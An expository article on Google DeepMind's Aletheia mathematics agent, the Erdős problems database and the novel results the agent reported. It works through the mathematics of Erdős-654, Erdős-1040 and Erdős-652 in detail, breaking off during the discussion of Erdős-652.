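# The Four Erdős Problems Aletheia Solved with Novel Autonomous Arguments

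## Aletheia, the Erdős problems and the four results

Aletheia is a mathematics research agent, a computer system that works through a problem in many steps without human guidance. Google DeepMind built it on Gemini Deep Think, a version of the company's Gemini language model for long and difficult reasoning. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, a team led by the company ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open in the main online database of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996).

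Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Aletheia correctly answered the intended question on 13 of the 700 problems. Others had already solved nine of the 13. The other four answers seem to be new, and Aletheia produced the arguments for them without human help. The table lists these four roughly from easiest to hardest; "Erdős-654" means problem 654 in the database.

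| Problem | Field | Question in plain words | Answer | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős-654 | Discrete geometry | If no four of n points in the plane lie on one circle, must some point have almost n different distances to the others? | No | In part |
| Erdős-1040 | Complex analysis | Take polynomials with leading coefficient 1 whose roots all lie in a given set, and look at the region where the polynomial's absolute value is below 1. Does the set's transfinite diameter, a measure of its size, settle how small the area of that region can get? | No | In part (the first of two questions) |
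| Erdős-652 | Discrete geometry | A few points of a large set can each have unusually few different distances to the rest. Does the lowest achievable count rise without limit, relative to √n, as one demands more such points? | Yes | In full |
| Erdős-1051 | Number theory | If whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … grow fast enough, is the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … always irrational, so that no fraction of whole numbers equals it? | Yes | In full |

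The experts on the team judged that none of the four results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises for anyone who knows the literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about the agent, proposes a scale of significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (landmark breakthrough). It puts Erdős-652, 654 and 1040 at level 0 and Erdős-1051 at level 1 ("minor novelty"). These low grades are fairly easy to believe, because a developer has little reason to underrate its own system.

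### Erdős and the database

Erdős travelled constantly and posed thousands of problems in papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world. He offered cash prizes for many of them, from $10 or $25 for a minor question to thousands of dollars for one that seemed hard or important. The problems were scattered across more than a thousand papers, and nobody had a full list.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began compiling a list of Erdős's problems in early 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom meant the list for private use and put it on a website mainly so he could access it anywhere. The site started with a couple of hundred problems. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, it had 1,179, of which 483 counted as solved. A snapshot of 17 October 2026 in *Erdős problems in the AI era*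 has 1,221 problems, 576 resolved and 645 unresolved.

Bloom chooses which problems to include and acknowledges that the choice is personal. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a published list of problems or offered money for it; a passing "can this be improved?" after a technical lemma usually does not. Bloom also rewords problems where Erdős's own statement is unclear or long-winded. Each entry is therefore Bloom's version of what Erdős asked, and it may group several questions under one number and one status. Deciding the status also takes some judgement. In a chat thread that Huschenbeth (2026) began under the title *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, Bloom said that when many of the problems count as solved is "somewhat of a matter of taste", giving the example of a statement proved for all sufficiently large numbers, with only a finite computation left to do.

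The entries also differ greatly in difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and had been forgotten by mathematicians until the website made them popular. The solutions to these problems were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But Problem 90, the unit distance conjecture, was famous in its field and the subject of numerous papers before an OpenAI model refuted it in May 2026. The claim that AI solved an Erdős problem can therefore describe either a routine exercise or a major result, and the problem's number doesn't indicate which.

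### What "open" means there

In the database, "open" means that Bloom, the site's owner, currently believes the problem is unsolved. He notes this in a disclaimer under each open problem and warns that a solution may already exist in the literature. He repeats the warning in the site's FAQ and advises readers to do their own search before investing serious effort.

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site and came across problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open. Sawhney had usually found references for such problems after enough searching on Google. This time, Sawhney told Scientific American for *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, ChatGPT supplied a reference at once. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial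 solutions to another 11.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced this on X as GPT-5 having "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, explaining that GPT-5 had found references he personally did not know. Weil deleted the post. A few days later, in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. The announcement was wrong, but Olson's description somewhat undersells the work, since Sawhney had set out to search the literature and the search succeeded where earlier ones had failed.

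A month later Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, put part of the Erdős work under "deep literature search" and another part under new results. Weil, Sawhney and Sellke are among the paper's authors. It also contains the definition of "open" that Feng and colleagues adopt, which is roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. When somebody posted a link to the Aletheia paper in Huschenbeth's thread, Yaël Dillies put it more briefly, "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published."

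Such a search can miss a solution because the paper containing it uses different terms or never mentions Erdős. A problem can also be listed as open in the database because nobody has written down its solution, even though the answer follows in one step from a published theorem. This was the case for Erdős-652, which Bloom, in *Erdős Problem #652*, now marks as proved. He treats the answer as an immediate consequence of a theorem of Mathialagan from 2021, more than four years before Aletheia's run.

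### How Aletheia works

Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think, which reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 with perfect solutions to five of the six problems. Olympiad problems need ingenuity, but their solutions run to a few pages and use only school mathematics. Research draws on a large literature, and the model made frequent mistakes and invented sources when it attempted research problems. Google DeepMind found that letting it reason for longer did not fix these problems, and built a three-part procedure around it. Each part makes its own series of calls to a Gemini model.

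1. The Generator takes the problem and writes out a complete candidate solution.
2. The Verifier reads the candidate and looks for errors.
3. If the Verifier finds fault, the Reviser alters the solution and the checking starts again.
4. The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution or when the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. In the second case Aletheia returns no solution.

Feng and colleagues observed that a model often catches its own mistakes in this way, even though the same kind of model writes and checks the solution, provided the finished solution is separated from the reasoning that led to it. They offer two possible explanations and do not decide between them. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it has to produce an answer. Or a long chain of reasoning may act as misleading support for its own conclusion, so that the model assigns a wrong solution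 a higher probability when the chain is in its context.

Aletheia's option to return nothing is useful because experts have limited time to check solutions. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. The Verifier was much less reliable on the Erdős problems, where it passed 212 candidates, most of them wrong.

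Aletheia also uses Google Search and browses the web. Internet access alone helped little, and the model largely stopped inventing papers only after extensive training in using these tools. It then made a subtler error, citing real papers for results they did not contain. In one output, it credits Janos Galambos with a "classical result" of 1976 on prime factors, but the work it cites contains no such result. Being able to run Python code made only a marginal difference, probably because the model already calculated well.

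Aletheia does all of this in ordinary mathematical prose. Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaProof instead wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. This check settles whether a proof is correct, but only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a system confined to it has few known theorems to build on. Lean also can't be used to check whether the formal statement matches what Erdős meant. Because Aletheia writes in prose, the Verifier's approval doesn't guarantee that a solution is correct, and people have to read every solution that passes. The "semi-autonomous" in the paper's title refers to this division of labour. Mathematicians judged the candidates, searched for earlier solutions, corrected small errors and rewrote the text for publication, but the core argument of each solution remained Aletheia's.

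### The four categories

Feng and colleagues sort the 13 results by what was new in them. They call a result an *autonomous resolution* if Aletheia found, as far as they can tell, the first correct solution to a problem. Erdős-652 and Erdős-1051 are in this category. A *partial AI solution* is, again as far as they can tell, the first correct solution to one question of a problem that contains several. Erdős-654 and Erdős-1040 are in this category. These four are the novel results.

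In an *independent rediscovery*, Aletheia produced a correct solution and people later found that one already existed. The four cases are Erdős-397, 659, 935 and 1089. Since Aletheia can read the web, the team checked its reasoning logs to make sure it had not copied the earlier solution. They cannot tell from the logs whether the model had absorbed the argument in training, a possibility Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". The remaining five (Erdős-333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105) are *literature identifications*, where Aletheia itself pointed to a published solution that the database had missed. These resemble what Sawhney and Sellke did with GPT-5 in October.

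This classification is provisional. Feng and colleagues counted five novel results in the first version of the paper, from January 2026, but four in the revision of 5 February, because a reader had recognised one of the arguments. They describe their classification as at best an upper bound on novelty. Like "open" in Bloom's database, "novel" here means only that a search found nothing. The team's search was much more thorough than a few Google queries, so the label is more reliable, but it can still be wrong.

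### Distinct distances and the notation for growth

Two of the four problems, Erdős-654 and Erdős-652, concern distinct distances, which are the different values among the distances between points of a set. For example, the corners of a square form six pairs but have only two distinct distances, the side and the diagonal.

In 1946 Erdős asked how few distinct distances n points in the plane can have, and proved that there are always at least about √n. His short proof uses circles. Let P be a corner of the smallest convex polygon containing all the points. If the other n − 1 points lie at K different distances from P, they lie on K circles centered at P. Let N be the number of points on the fullest circle; then K times N is at least n − 1. Because P is a corner of the polygon, these N points lie within one half of their circle. Their distances from the first point therefore increase along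 the arc, which gives N − 1 distinct distances. Since K and N cannot both be much smaller than √n, the set has at least about √n distinct distances.

Erdős-654 and Erdős-652 both concern R(x), the number of distinct distances from a point x to the rest of the set. For a square together with its centre, R is 1 at the centre, because all four corners are equally far away. R is 3 at each corner, because the centre, the adjacent corners and the opposite corner are at different distances. Erdős-654 is about how large R must be at the point where it is largest, while Erdős-652 is about the points where R is smallest.

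Mathematicians state such results for large n and write o(1) for any quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows, such as 1/n or 1/√n. So (1 − o(1))n means n times a factor that approaches 1. For example, n − √n has this form. It is 90% of n when n is 100 and 99.9% when n is a million. Three quarters of n does not have this form, because the factor stays at 3/4 however large n becomes. In problem 654, Erdős asked whether some point must have at least (1 − o(1))n distinct distances. To show that the answer is no, it is enough to build ever larger sets in which every point has fewer than three quarters of n distinct distances.

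The notation f(k) = Ω(g(k)), with a capital omega, means that f(k) is at least c·g(k) for some fixed positive number c, once k is large enough. A capital O gives an upper bound in the same way. In Aletheia's solution to Erdős-652, the lower bound is proportional to the fourth root of k, where k is the number of points with few distances. This bound grows slowly, since k has to increase 16-fold for it to double, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number, which is all Erdős asked for. The notation leaves c unspecified, so a result in this form doesn't give an actual number for any particular k.

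## Erdős-654: points with no four on a circle

Erdős-654 is the easiest of the four problems, and its solution needs only school geometry and some arithmetic with powers of 2 and 3. Erdős asked whether, among any n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have at least (1 − o(1))n distinct distances to the others. Each point has n − 1 distances, counting repeats, so he was asking whether every large set of this kind contains a point whose distances are almost all different.

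The condition that no four points lie on a circle excludes the regular n-gon. A regular n-gon is symmetric about the line through any corner and the centre, so the other corners come in pairs at equal distances from that corner, giving only about n/2 distinct distances. In *Some Old and New Problems in Combinatorial Geometry*, Erdős gives this as the reason for imposing the same condition in a related question.

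### The easy lower bound

The condition also gives a lower bound on R(x), the number of distinct distances from any point x. As in Erdős's 1946 proof, the other n − 1 points lie on R(x) circles centred at x. No circle contains four points of the set, so each of these circles holds at most three, and R(x) is at least (n − 1)/3.

With 40 points, for example, each point has at least 13 distinct distances to the others, out of a possible 39. Erdős asked whether there is always a point with close to the maximum number.

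### Aletheia's counterexample

Aletheia showed that it doesn't. The counterexample uses mirror symmetry, as the polygon does, but its points lie on two perpendicular axes instead of a circle. Two points that mirror each other across the vertical axis are equally far from every point on that axis. If half of the set lies on each axis, in mirrored pairs, then half of each point's distances to the other axis are repeats, which is a quarter of all its distances.

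The remaining step is to choose positions so that no four points lie on a circle. For a whole number m of at least 10, Aletheia placed points at heights 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ on the vertical axis and at positions 2ʲ and −2ʲ on the horizontal axis, where k and j each take the m values from 10 to m + 9. Each axis holds 2m points, so n = 4m.

Suppose that some circle passes through four of these points. A circle meets a straight line at most twice, so two of the four must be on the vertical axis, at heights y₁ and y₂, and two on the horizontal axis, at positions x₁ and x₂. Then x₁x₂ = y₁y₂ by the power-of-a-point theorem. This follows from the general equation of a circle, x² + y² + ax + by + c = 0. Setting y = 0 gives x² + ax + c = 0, whose solutions x₁ and x₂ multiply to c. Setting x = 0 gives y² + by + c = 0, whose solutions y₁ and y₂ also multiply to c.

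Apart from sign, x₁x₂ is a product of two powers of 2, so it is a power of 2, and y₁y₂ is likewise a power of 3. A whole number greater than 1 has only one prime factorization, so it can't be both, and the supposed circle doesn't exist. For example, the circle through (0, 3), (0, −3) and (2, 0) meets the horizontal axis again where 2x = −9, at x = −4.5, and 4.5 isn't a power of 2.

A point on the vertical axis has m distinct distances to the points on the horizontal axis, one for each mirrored pair. The 2m − 1 other points on its own axis add at most 2m − 1 more. The total is therefore at most 3m − 1, which is less than 3m = 3n/4. The same count works for a point on the horizontal axis.

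When m = 10, the exponents run from 10 to 19 and the set has 40 points. Each point has 10 distances to points on the other axis and at most 19 to points on its own, so at most 29 in total. The conjecture concerns large n, so this one set doesn't refute it, but m can be arbitrarily large, and the ratio of distances to points always stays below three quarters. If n isn't a multiple of 4, deleting up to three points from the next larger set gives a set of n points. Deleting points can't put four of the remaining ones on a circle or add a distance, so the maximum number of distances from any point is still about 3n/4.

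The easy lower bound and this construction leave a wide gap, between n/3 and 3n/4, for the number of distinct distances that some point must have. Constructions with all points on two lines cannot lower the upper bound to n/3. One of the lines holds at least half of the points, and the outermost point on that line has different distances to all the others on it, so it has at least n/2 − 1 distinct distances.

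### A lemma the bound doesn't need

The longest part of Aletheia's written proof is a lemma that the distance between a point on one axis and a point on the other is always irrational. Distances between points on the same axis are whole numbers, so no distance can occur in both groups.

By Pythagoras, the distance between a point on one axis and a point on the other is the square root of 9ᵏ + 4ʲ. If this were a whole number z, then (z − 3ᵏ)(z + 3ᵏ) would equal 4ʲ, so both factors would be powers of 2. They differ by 2·3ᵏ, which is divisible by 2 but not by 4, so the smaller factor must be 2. That makes 3ᵏ one less than a power of 2, and a short argument with remainders leaves only k = 1, which gives the right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Aletheia's exponents start at 10, which excludes this triangle. The proof then treats points on the horizontal axis as a second case, although it has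 to rule out the same equation.

The upper bound of 3m − 1 doesn't depend on any of this, because it comes from adding the two counts. If some distance occurred in both groups, the point would have fewer distinct distances, which only helps the counterexample. The exponents could just as well start at 1.

Anyone who still wants to separate the two groups can do it with a one-line parity argument. Distances along one axis are sums or differences of two odd numbers or of two even numbers, so they are even. The square of a distance between the axes is 9ᵏ + 4ʲ, an odd number plus an even one, so it is odd, and the two distances can't be equal. Feng and colleagues remark that Aletheia's outputs were far wordier than a journal paper would be. This lemma, which they kept in their rewritten version, is a good example. It is correct, but a human referee would probably have asked them to remove it.

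The separation also allows an exact count of the distances from each point, which the proof does not need. In the 40-point set, the point at height 3¹⁰ = 59,049 is 118,098 away from both its mirror image and the point at height 3¹¹ = 177,147. It therefore has 18 distinct distances along its axis, not 19, and 28 in total. Similar coincidences occur at most of the other points. In all, 34 points have 28 distances and six, near the ends of the axes, have 29, so the bound of 29 is exact for this set.

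The separation also limits circles centred at a point of the set. Such a circle meets each axis at most twice and can't pass through other points of the set on both axes, so it contains at most two other points. Erdős offered $25 for a question with exactly this extra condition, which guarantees that every point has at least (n − 1)/2 distinct distances. He asked whether some point must exceed n/2 by a fixed percentage. Aletheia's set satisfies the condition but doesn't decide the question, since its points have nearly 3n/4 distances each. Erdős and the geometer János Pach also suggested that (1 − o(1))n might hold under this condition. If they meant to allow three points on a line, Aletheia's set refutes that suggestion too.

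### Why the result counts as partial

Aletheia answered the problem as Erdős worded it in a 1997 paper. Feng and colleagues note that Erdős called the conjecture "perhaps too optimistic" in that paper. A negative answer was therefore not very surprising, and the counterexample is simple enough that people may not have spent much time looking for one.

Earlier versions of the problem had a second condition, that no three points lie on a line. Erdős includes both conditions in *Some Combinatorial and Metric Problems in Geometry*, published in the proceedings of a 1985 conference, where he takes points in general position. Aletheia's set is far from meeting the second condition, since half of its points lie on a single line.

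In that paper, Erdős was "sure" that, for some fixed positive c, some point always has more than (1 + c)n/3 distances, a small improvement on the easy bound. He also asked whether there are sets in general position in which every point has fewer than (1 − c)n distances. A positive answer would refute the (1 − o(1))n conjecture for general position. Erdős found it "rather frustrating" that he had made no progress on either problem.

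Aletheia's construction gives what the second question asks for, with c = 1/4, but only without the condition on lines. It doesn't bear on the first question, because 3/4 is well above 1/3. Erdős thought the first statement might hold even without the condition on lines, and the construction is consistent with that.

Aletheia identified the additional condition and gave an answer for that case too, but the answer was wrong, and Feng and colleagues left it out of their paper. They call the result partial for this reason, even though it fully answers the question as Bloom's database then stated it. The label is a little odd because the other "part" is an older version of the database's single question, but it is the more cautious choice. The Verifier had passed an output with one right answer and one wrong one, which shows a limit of Aletheia's checking.

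### The version with no three points on a line

Moving Aletheia's points slightly off their lines would not produce a counterexample in general position. Suppose two pairs of points have the same mirror line, so that the points in each pair are mirror images of each other across it. If the pairs sit at different places along the mirror line, the four points are the corners of an isosceles trapezoid or a rectangle, which always lie on a circle. If the pairs sit at the same place, all four points lie on one line, as Aletheia's do. Neither arrangement is allowed in general position, so no line can be the mirror for more than one pair. The repeated distances in a counterexample would have to arise in some other way.

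Even Erdős's weaker conjecture is difficult to prove, for a different reason. If a point x is equally far from two other points a and b, then x lies on the perpendicular bisector of a and b. If no three points are on a line, that bisector contains at most two points of the set. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are at most n(n − 1) cases of a point being equally far from a pair, an average of at most n − 1 for each x. If every point had only (n − 1)/3 distances, the fewest possible, with three points on each circle centered at it, then each x would account for exactly n − 1 cases, because three points on a circle form three pairs. The count allows this, so using both conditions in this way gives no better bound than the circle condition alone.

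*A refinement of Szemerédi's distinct-distance bound for points in general position* (2026) addresses a related question. It proves that n points with no three on a line have at least ⌊n/3⌋ + 1 distinct distances in the whole set, where ⌊n/3⌋ means n/3 rounded down. For 40 points that is 14. The proof treats the largest distance separately because it occurs only between corners of the smallest convex polygon containing all the points. A bound on the whole set doesn't settle Erdős-654, because the distances may be spread over many points without any one point having a large share.

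An implication does hold in the other direction. If every set in general position had a point with (1 − o(1))n distances, the whole set would have at least that many, since it includes all the distances from that point. According to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 98*, which states the corresponding question about whole sets, Erdős could not even prove that n points in general position always have at least n distances. Proving the strict version of the conjecture would therefore come very close to proving something Erdős could not. Refuting it might be much easier, because a single family of examples would be enough. The strict version appears to be still open.

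## Erdős-1040: polynomials, areas and transfinite diameter

For Erdős-1040, as for Erdős-654, Aletheia found a simple counterexample to one part of the problem and gave a wrong argument for another. The problem dates from the 1958 paper *Metric properties of polynomials*, in which Erdős, Herzog and Piranian studied how small certain regions of the complex plane can be. In this plane, the point (x, y) represents the complex number x + iy.

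A polynomial f with leading coefficient 1 and roots z₁, …, zₙ has the form f(z) = (z − z₁)(z − z₂)⋯(z − zₙ), so |f(z)| is the product of the distances from z to the roots. Let E(f) be the region where this product is less than 1. If f(z) = zⁿ, all the roots are at 0 and E(f) is the disc of radius 1 around 0, which has area π. George Pólya proved in 1928 that no polynomial with leading coefficient 1 gives a larger area.

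Moving the roots apart makes the region smaller. If f has one root at 0 and one at 5, a point near 0 is about 5 away from the other root, so the product is below 1 only if the point lies within about 1/5 of 0. E(f) is then roughly two discs of radius 1/5, with a total area of about 0.25. Krishnapur, Lundberg and Ramachandran (2025) note in *On the area of polynomial lemniscates* that moving the roots apart can make the area as small as one likes unless something limits where the roots may lie.

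Erdős, Herzog and Piranian therefore required all the roots to lie in a fixed closed set F. They wrote μ(F) for the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the area of E(f) over all such polynomials f, which may have any degree and repeated roots. For example, if F = {0}, the only polynomials are the powers of z, and μ(F) = π.

### Transfinite diameter

The transfinite diameter measures how far apart a large number of points in F can be on average. For each n, let dₙ be the largest possible geometric mean of the pairwise distances between n points of F. Then d₂ is the ordinary diameter. As n grows, dₙ never increases, and its limit is the transfinite diameter of F.

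On a circle of radius 1, the best choice is n equally spaced points, which gives dₙ equal to the (n − 1)th root of n. This is 2 for two points, about 1.29 for 10 and about 1.05 for 100, and the limit is 1. The transfinite diameter of a disc is its radius, and that of a line segment is a quarter of its length. The unit disc and the segment from −2 to 2 therefore both have transfinite diameter 1, although the disc has area π and the segment has area 0. Most of the later papers use the term logarithmic capacity, which equals the transfinite diameter for bounded closed sets.

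### The two questions

Erdős, Herzog and Piranian asked whether the transfinite diameter of a closed infinite set F determines μ(F). In particular, they asked whether μ(F) is zero whenever the transfinite diameter is at least 1, a problem known in later work as the vanishing question.

They already knew that μ(F) is zero for the unit disc. If the transfinite diameter determined μ(F), then μ(F) would be zero for every set of transfinite diameter 1. It would also be zero for every set of larger transfinite diameter, because a disc with that transfinite diameter contains the unit disc and so also has μ equal to zero. A yes to the general question would therefore have settled the vanishing question too, but a no leaves it open.

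The number 1 appears in the question because Erdős and colleagues could prove that μ(F) is positive when F has transfinite diameter less than 1. In that case, some polynomial with roots t₁, …, tₘ in F has absolute value below 1 on all of F, and there is a small distance ρ > 0 such that this stays true if each tⱼ moves by at most ρ. Let f be any polynomial with roots in F, and let sⱼ be the point where |f| is largest on the disc of radius ρ around tⱼ. The product of |f(s₁)|, …, |f(sₘ)| is the product of all the distances between the points sⱼ and the roots of f. Each root of f lies in F, so its distances to s₁, …, sₘ multiply to less than 1, and the whole product is therefore less than 1. At least one |f(sⱼ)| must then be less than 1, so E(f) contains the whole disc around that tⱼ. The area of E(f) is therefore at least πρ² for every such f.

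### Aletheia's two sets

Finite sets give an easy counterexample to the general question. The set {0} has μ(F) = π, while {0, 5} has μ(F) at most about 0.25. Both have transfinite diameter zero, because any three points chosen from either set include a repeat, and so a distance of zero. The problem requires F to be infinite, which excludes these examples, so Aletheia's construction adds an infinite sequence of points next to each original one.

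Its first set, F₁, consists of 0 and the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The second, F₂, consists of F₁ and a copy of F₁ shifted to the right by a distance R > 4. Both sets are closed, bounded and countable (their points can be listed in a sequence). Every such set has transfinite diameter zero. Aletheia stated this without proof or citation, and Feng and colleagues added a reference.

It is also easy to check directly. For any ε > 0, only finitely many points of F₁ lie farther than ε from 0. Among a very large number of points chosen from F₁, nearly all pairs therefore have both members within ε of 0, so they are at most ε apart. No pair is more than 1 apart, so the limit of dₙ can't exceed ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the limit is zero. The points of F₂ gather near 0 and near R. At least about half of the pairs have both members near 0 or both near R, which is enough to bring the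 geometric mean of the distances down to zero.

**A lower bound for F₁.** All roots lie between 0 and 1, so each root is at most 1/2 from the point 1/2. Any point inside the disc of radius 1/2 around 1/2 is then less than 1 from every root. The product of these distances is also below 1, so E(f) contains the disc and has an area of at least π/4, about 0.79. E(f) also contains the overlap of the unit discs around 0 and 1, which has a larger area of about 1.23, but π/4 is enough.

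**An upper bound for F₂.** Aletheia needed only one polynomial with a small region, and it used f(z) = z(z − R), which has roots at 0 and R. Completing the square gives f(z) = (z − R/2)² − R²/4. If u = (z − R/2)², then |f(z)| < 1 means that u lies in the disc of radius 1 around R²/4, which has area π. Each u in the disc comes from two values of z, one for each square root. Taking a square root multiplies small areas near u by 1/(4|u|), so the two together give a factor of 1/(2|u|). Since |u| is at least R²/4 − 1 on the disc, the area of E(f) is at most π/(2(R²/4 − 1)) = 2π/(R² − 4).

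For R = 5 this upper bound is 2π/21, or about 0.30, while μ(F₁) is at least 0.79. The two sets have the same transfinite diameter but different values of μ, so the transfinite diameter does not determine μ(F). Aletheia's proof requires R to be sufficiently large, but its condition R > 4 is already enough, because the upper bound is then below π/6, or about 0.52.

The change of variables isn't necessary either. *A solution to the Erdős Problem #1040* (Tzachristas, 2026) uses only the triangle inequality to bound the same kind of region in a different part of the problem. If the distances from z to two roots multiply to less than 1, the smaller distance is less than 1. If the roots are D apart, with D greater than 2, the larger distance is then more than D − 1, so the smaller one is less than 1/(D − 1). The region therefore lies in two discs of that radius, so its area is at most 2π/(D − 1)².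 For D = 5 this gives 0.39, which is weaker than Aletheia's bound but well below 0.79.

### What the counterexample leaves open

Outside the extreme case of sets with transfinite diameter zero, the transfinite diameter of F does not in general determine μ(F). Ghosh and Ramachandran (2026), in *A note on the Erdős minimal area problem*, credit the AI-assisted counterexample and then give their own for every transfinite diameter strictly between 0 and 1. They compare a disc to a pair of short intervals that lie far apart.

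The disc of radius 1/2 around 0 has transfinite diameter 1/2. Every point inside it is less than 1 from every root, so E(f) again has an area of at least π/4. The union of the intervals from 10 to about 10.05 and from about −10.05 to −10 also has transfinite diameter 1/2. With one root at 10 and one at −10, Aletheia's formula for R = 20 gives an area of at most about 0.016. This example uses Aletheia's idea that distant roots make the region small, but the sets here are less degenerate than Aletheia's.

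These examples all have a transfinite diameter below 1, so they don't bear on the vanishing question, which seems to have interested Erdős more. In 1940 he stated that the area of E(f) always exceeds some positive constant when the roots lie in the unit disc, but his unpublished argument was wrong. Erdős, Herzog and Piranian corrected this in 1958 using a theorem of Gerald MacLane, and the vanishing question asks how far the corrected result extends. Erdős returned to the question in later papers for sets of transfinite diameter 1, noting that the general case was open. In 1980 he also included the smallest possible area for roots in the unit disc among his favourite problems on polynomials. Aletheia therefore answered the question as posed, but probably not the part Erdős cared about most.

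### The mistaken use of a 2025 result

Aletheia tried to answer the vanishing question by reducing it to a 2025 paper by Krishnapur and colleagues ([KLR25] in Feng and colleagues' bibliography). The reduction was incorrect, so Feng and colleagues left it out and classed the result as a partial AI solution.

Krishnapur and colleagues proved that μ(F) = 0 if F has transfinite diameter 1 and is the closure of a bounded open set whose boundary curves have continuous second derivatives. The theorem covers the unit disc but not segments, circles or fractals. The same three mathematicians had an earlier result for transfinite diameters above 1, which also needed a regularity condition. Neither theorem covers arbitrary closed sets.

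However, Krishnapur and colleagues mention only "a compact set K of unit capacity" in their abstract, where they present the theorem as an affirmative answer to the 1958 question. They state the smoothness condition in the introduction and the theorem itself. Feng and colleagues don't explain how the error arose, but Aletheia may have relied on the abstract. A person who read only the abstract could easily have made the same mistake. The Verifier passed the error, which resembles Aletheia's habit of citing real papers for results they don't contain.

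### The answer to the vanishing question

Mathematicians have since answered the vanishing question in two steps. In April 2026, Ghosh and Ramachandran first proved that μ(F) = 0 for every bounded closed set with transfinite diameter t greater than 1, without any regularity condition. They take the n points of F whose pairwise distances have the largest possible product and use them as the roots of f. The product of the distances from each root to the others is then at least tⁿ⁻¹. This makes |f| rise so steeply near each root that it reaches 1 within a distance of roughly t⁻ⁿ. E(f) has at most n pieces of about this size, so its area shrinks roughly like t⁻²ⁿ. If t = 2, each additional root reduces the area by a factor of about four. They also proved that no other choice of roots gives a faster exponential rate.

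The case t = 1 is harder. Since |f(z)| is a product of distances, E(f) is the region where the average logarithm of the distance from z to the roots is negative. A bounded closed set of positive transfinite diameter has an equilibrium distribution, a way of spreading the roots that makes this average equal to log t at almost every point of the set. Outside the set and any holes it encloses, the average is larger. If t is greater than 1, log t is positive and E(f) can have almost no area. If t = 1, the average is 0 at almost every point of the set, which is exactly the cutoff for belonging to E(f).

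For the unit disc, the equilibrium distribution spreads the roots evenly around the circle, so the natural polynomial to try is zⁿ − 1, whose roots are n equally spaced points. But as n grows, the area of its region approaches π/2, which is half the area of the disc.

One can do better by shifting the distribution slightly to make the average positive on most of the disc. The change in the average is a harmonic function, so its value at the centre of any circle inside the disc equals its mean over that circle. The change is zero at the centre of the disc, so it can't be positive everywhere. But it can be positive outside a narrow corridor from the centre to the edge if it is very negative inside. Narrowing the corridor then reduces the area of E(f).

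Krishnapur and colleagues carried out this strategy for sets with smooth boundaries. In September 2026 Tzachristas, working with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, proved that it works for every bounded closed set of transfinite diameter 1. The main difficulty is to find a shift that produces the required harmonic function without making the number of roots negative anywhere. Tzachristas does this by averaging distributions known to be at most a fixed multiple of the equilibrium distribution, so that a small enough shift leaves a positive density of roots. Unbounded sets are easy because they contain pairs of points arbitrarily far apart, so the triangle-inequality bound applies.

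The answer to the vanishing question is therefore yes, proved nine months after Aletheia's run. The transfinite diameter determines μ(F) when the diameter is at least 1, because μ(F) is then always zero, but the counterexamples show that it does not when the diameter is smaller.

Even a transfinite diameter of exactly 1 doesn't determine how quickly the smallest area approaches zero as the degree n increases. For the segment from −2 to 2, Ghosh and Ramachandran found that the area decreases at least as fast as a constant times 1/n. For the unit disc, Krishnapur and colleagues had shown that it can't decrease faster than a constant times 1/log n. *Sharp order in Erdős's minimum-area problem for polynomial lemniscates* (Pendyala, 2026) proved that this is the correct order. At that rate, halving the area requires roughly squaring the degree.

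## Erdős-652: points that see few distances

Erdős-652 concerns a set of n points, numbered so that R(x₁) ≤ R(x₂) ≤ … ≤ R(xₙ), where R(x) is the number of distinct distances from x to the other points. Erdős asked how small R(xₖ) can be for a fixed k when n is large. For R(xₖ) to be small, k points must each have few distinct distances, but the other n − k points can have any number.

He compared R(xₖ) with √n. Let αₖ be the smallest number such that, for every large enough n, some set of n points has R(xₖ) < αₖ√n. The question is whether αₖ tends to infinity as k increases. If αₖ always stayed below 100, for example, a large enough set could contain any number of points with fewer than 100√n distances each. Aletheia proved that αₖ does tend to infinity.

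### Why √n is the natural scale

A single point can have just one distance to the others, if they all lie on a circle around it, but two points can't both have few distances when n is large. Any other point p lies on one circle around x₁ and one around x₂, and two circles with different centres meet in at most two points. Each pair of distances therefore corresponds to at most two choices of p. There are at most R(x₁)R(x₂) such pairs, so n − 2 ≤ 2R(x₁)R(x₂). Since R(x₂) is at least as large as R(x₁), it must be at least √((n − 2)/2), or about 0.71√n.

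This bound is essentially the best possible. If two centres are at distance 1 and each has 50 circles around it, with all radii between 0.9 and 1.1, then every circle around the first centre crosses every circle around the second twice, which gives 5,000 crossing points. Adding the centres makes a set of n = 5,002 points, in which each centre has at most 51 different distances to the other points, or about 0.72√n.

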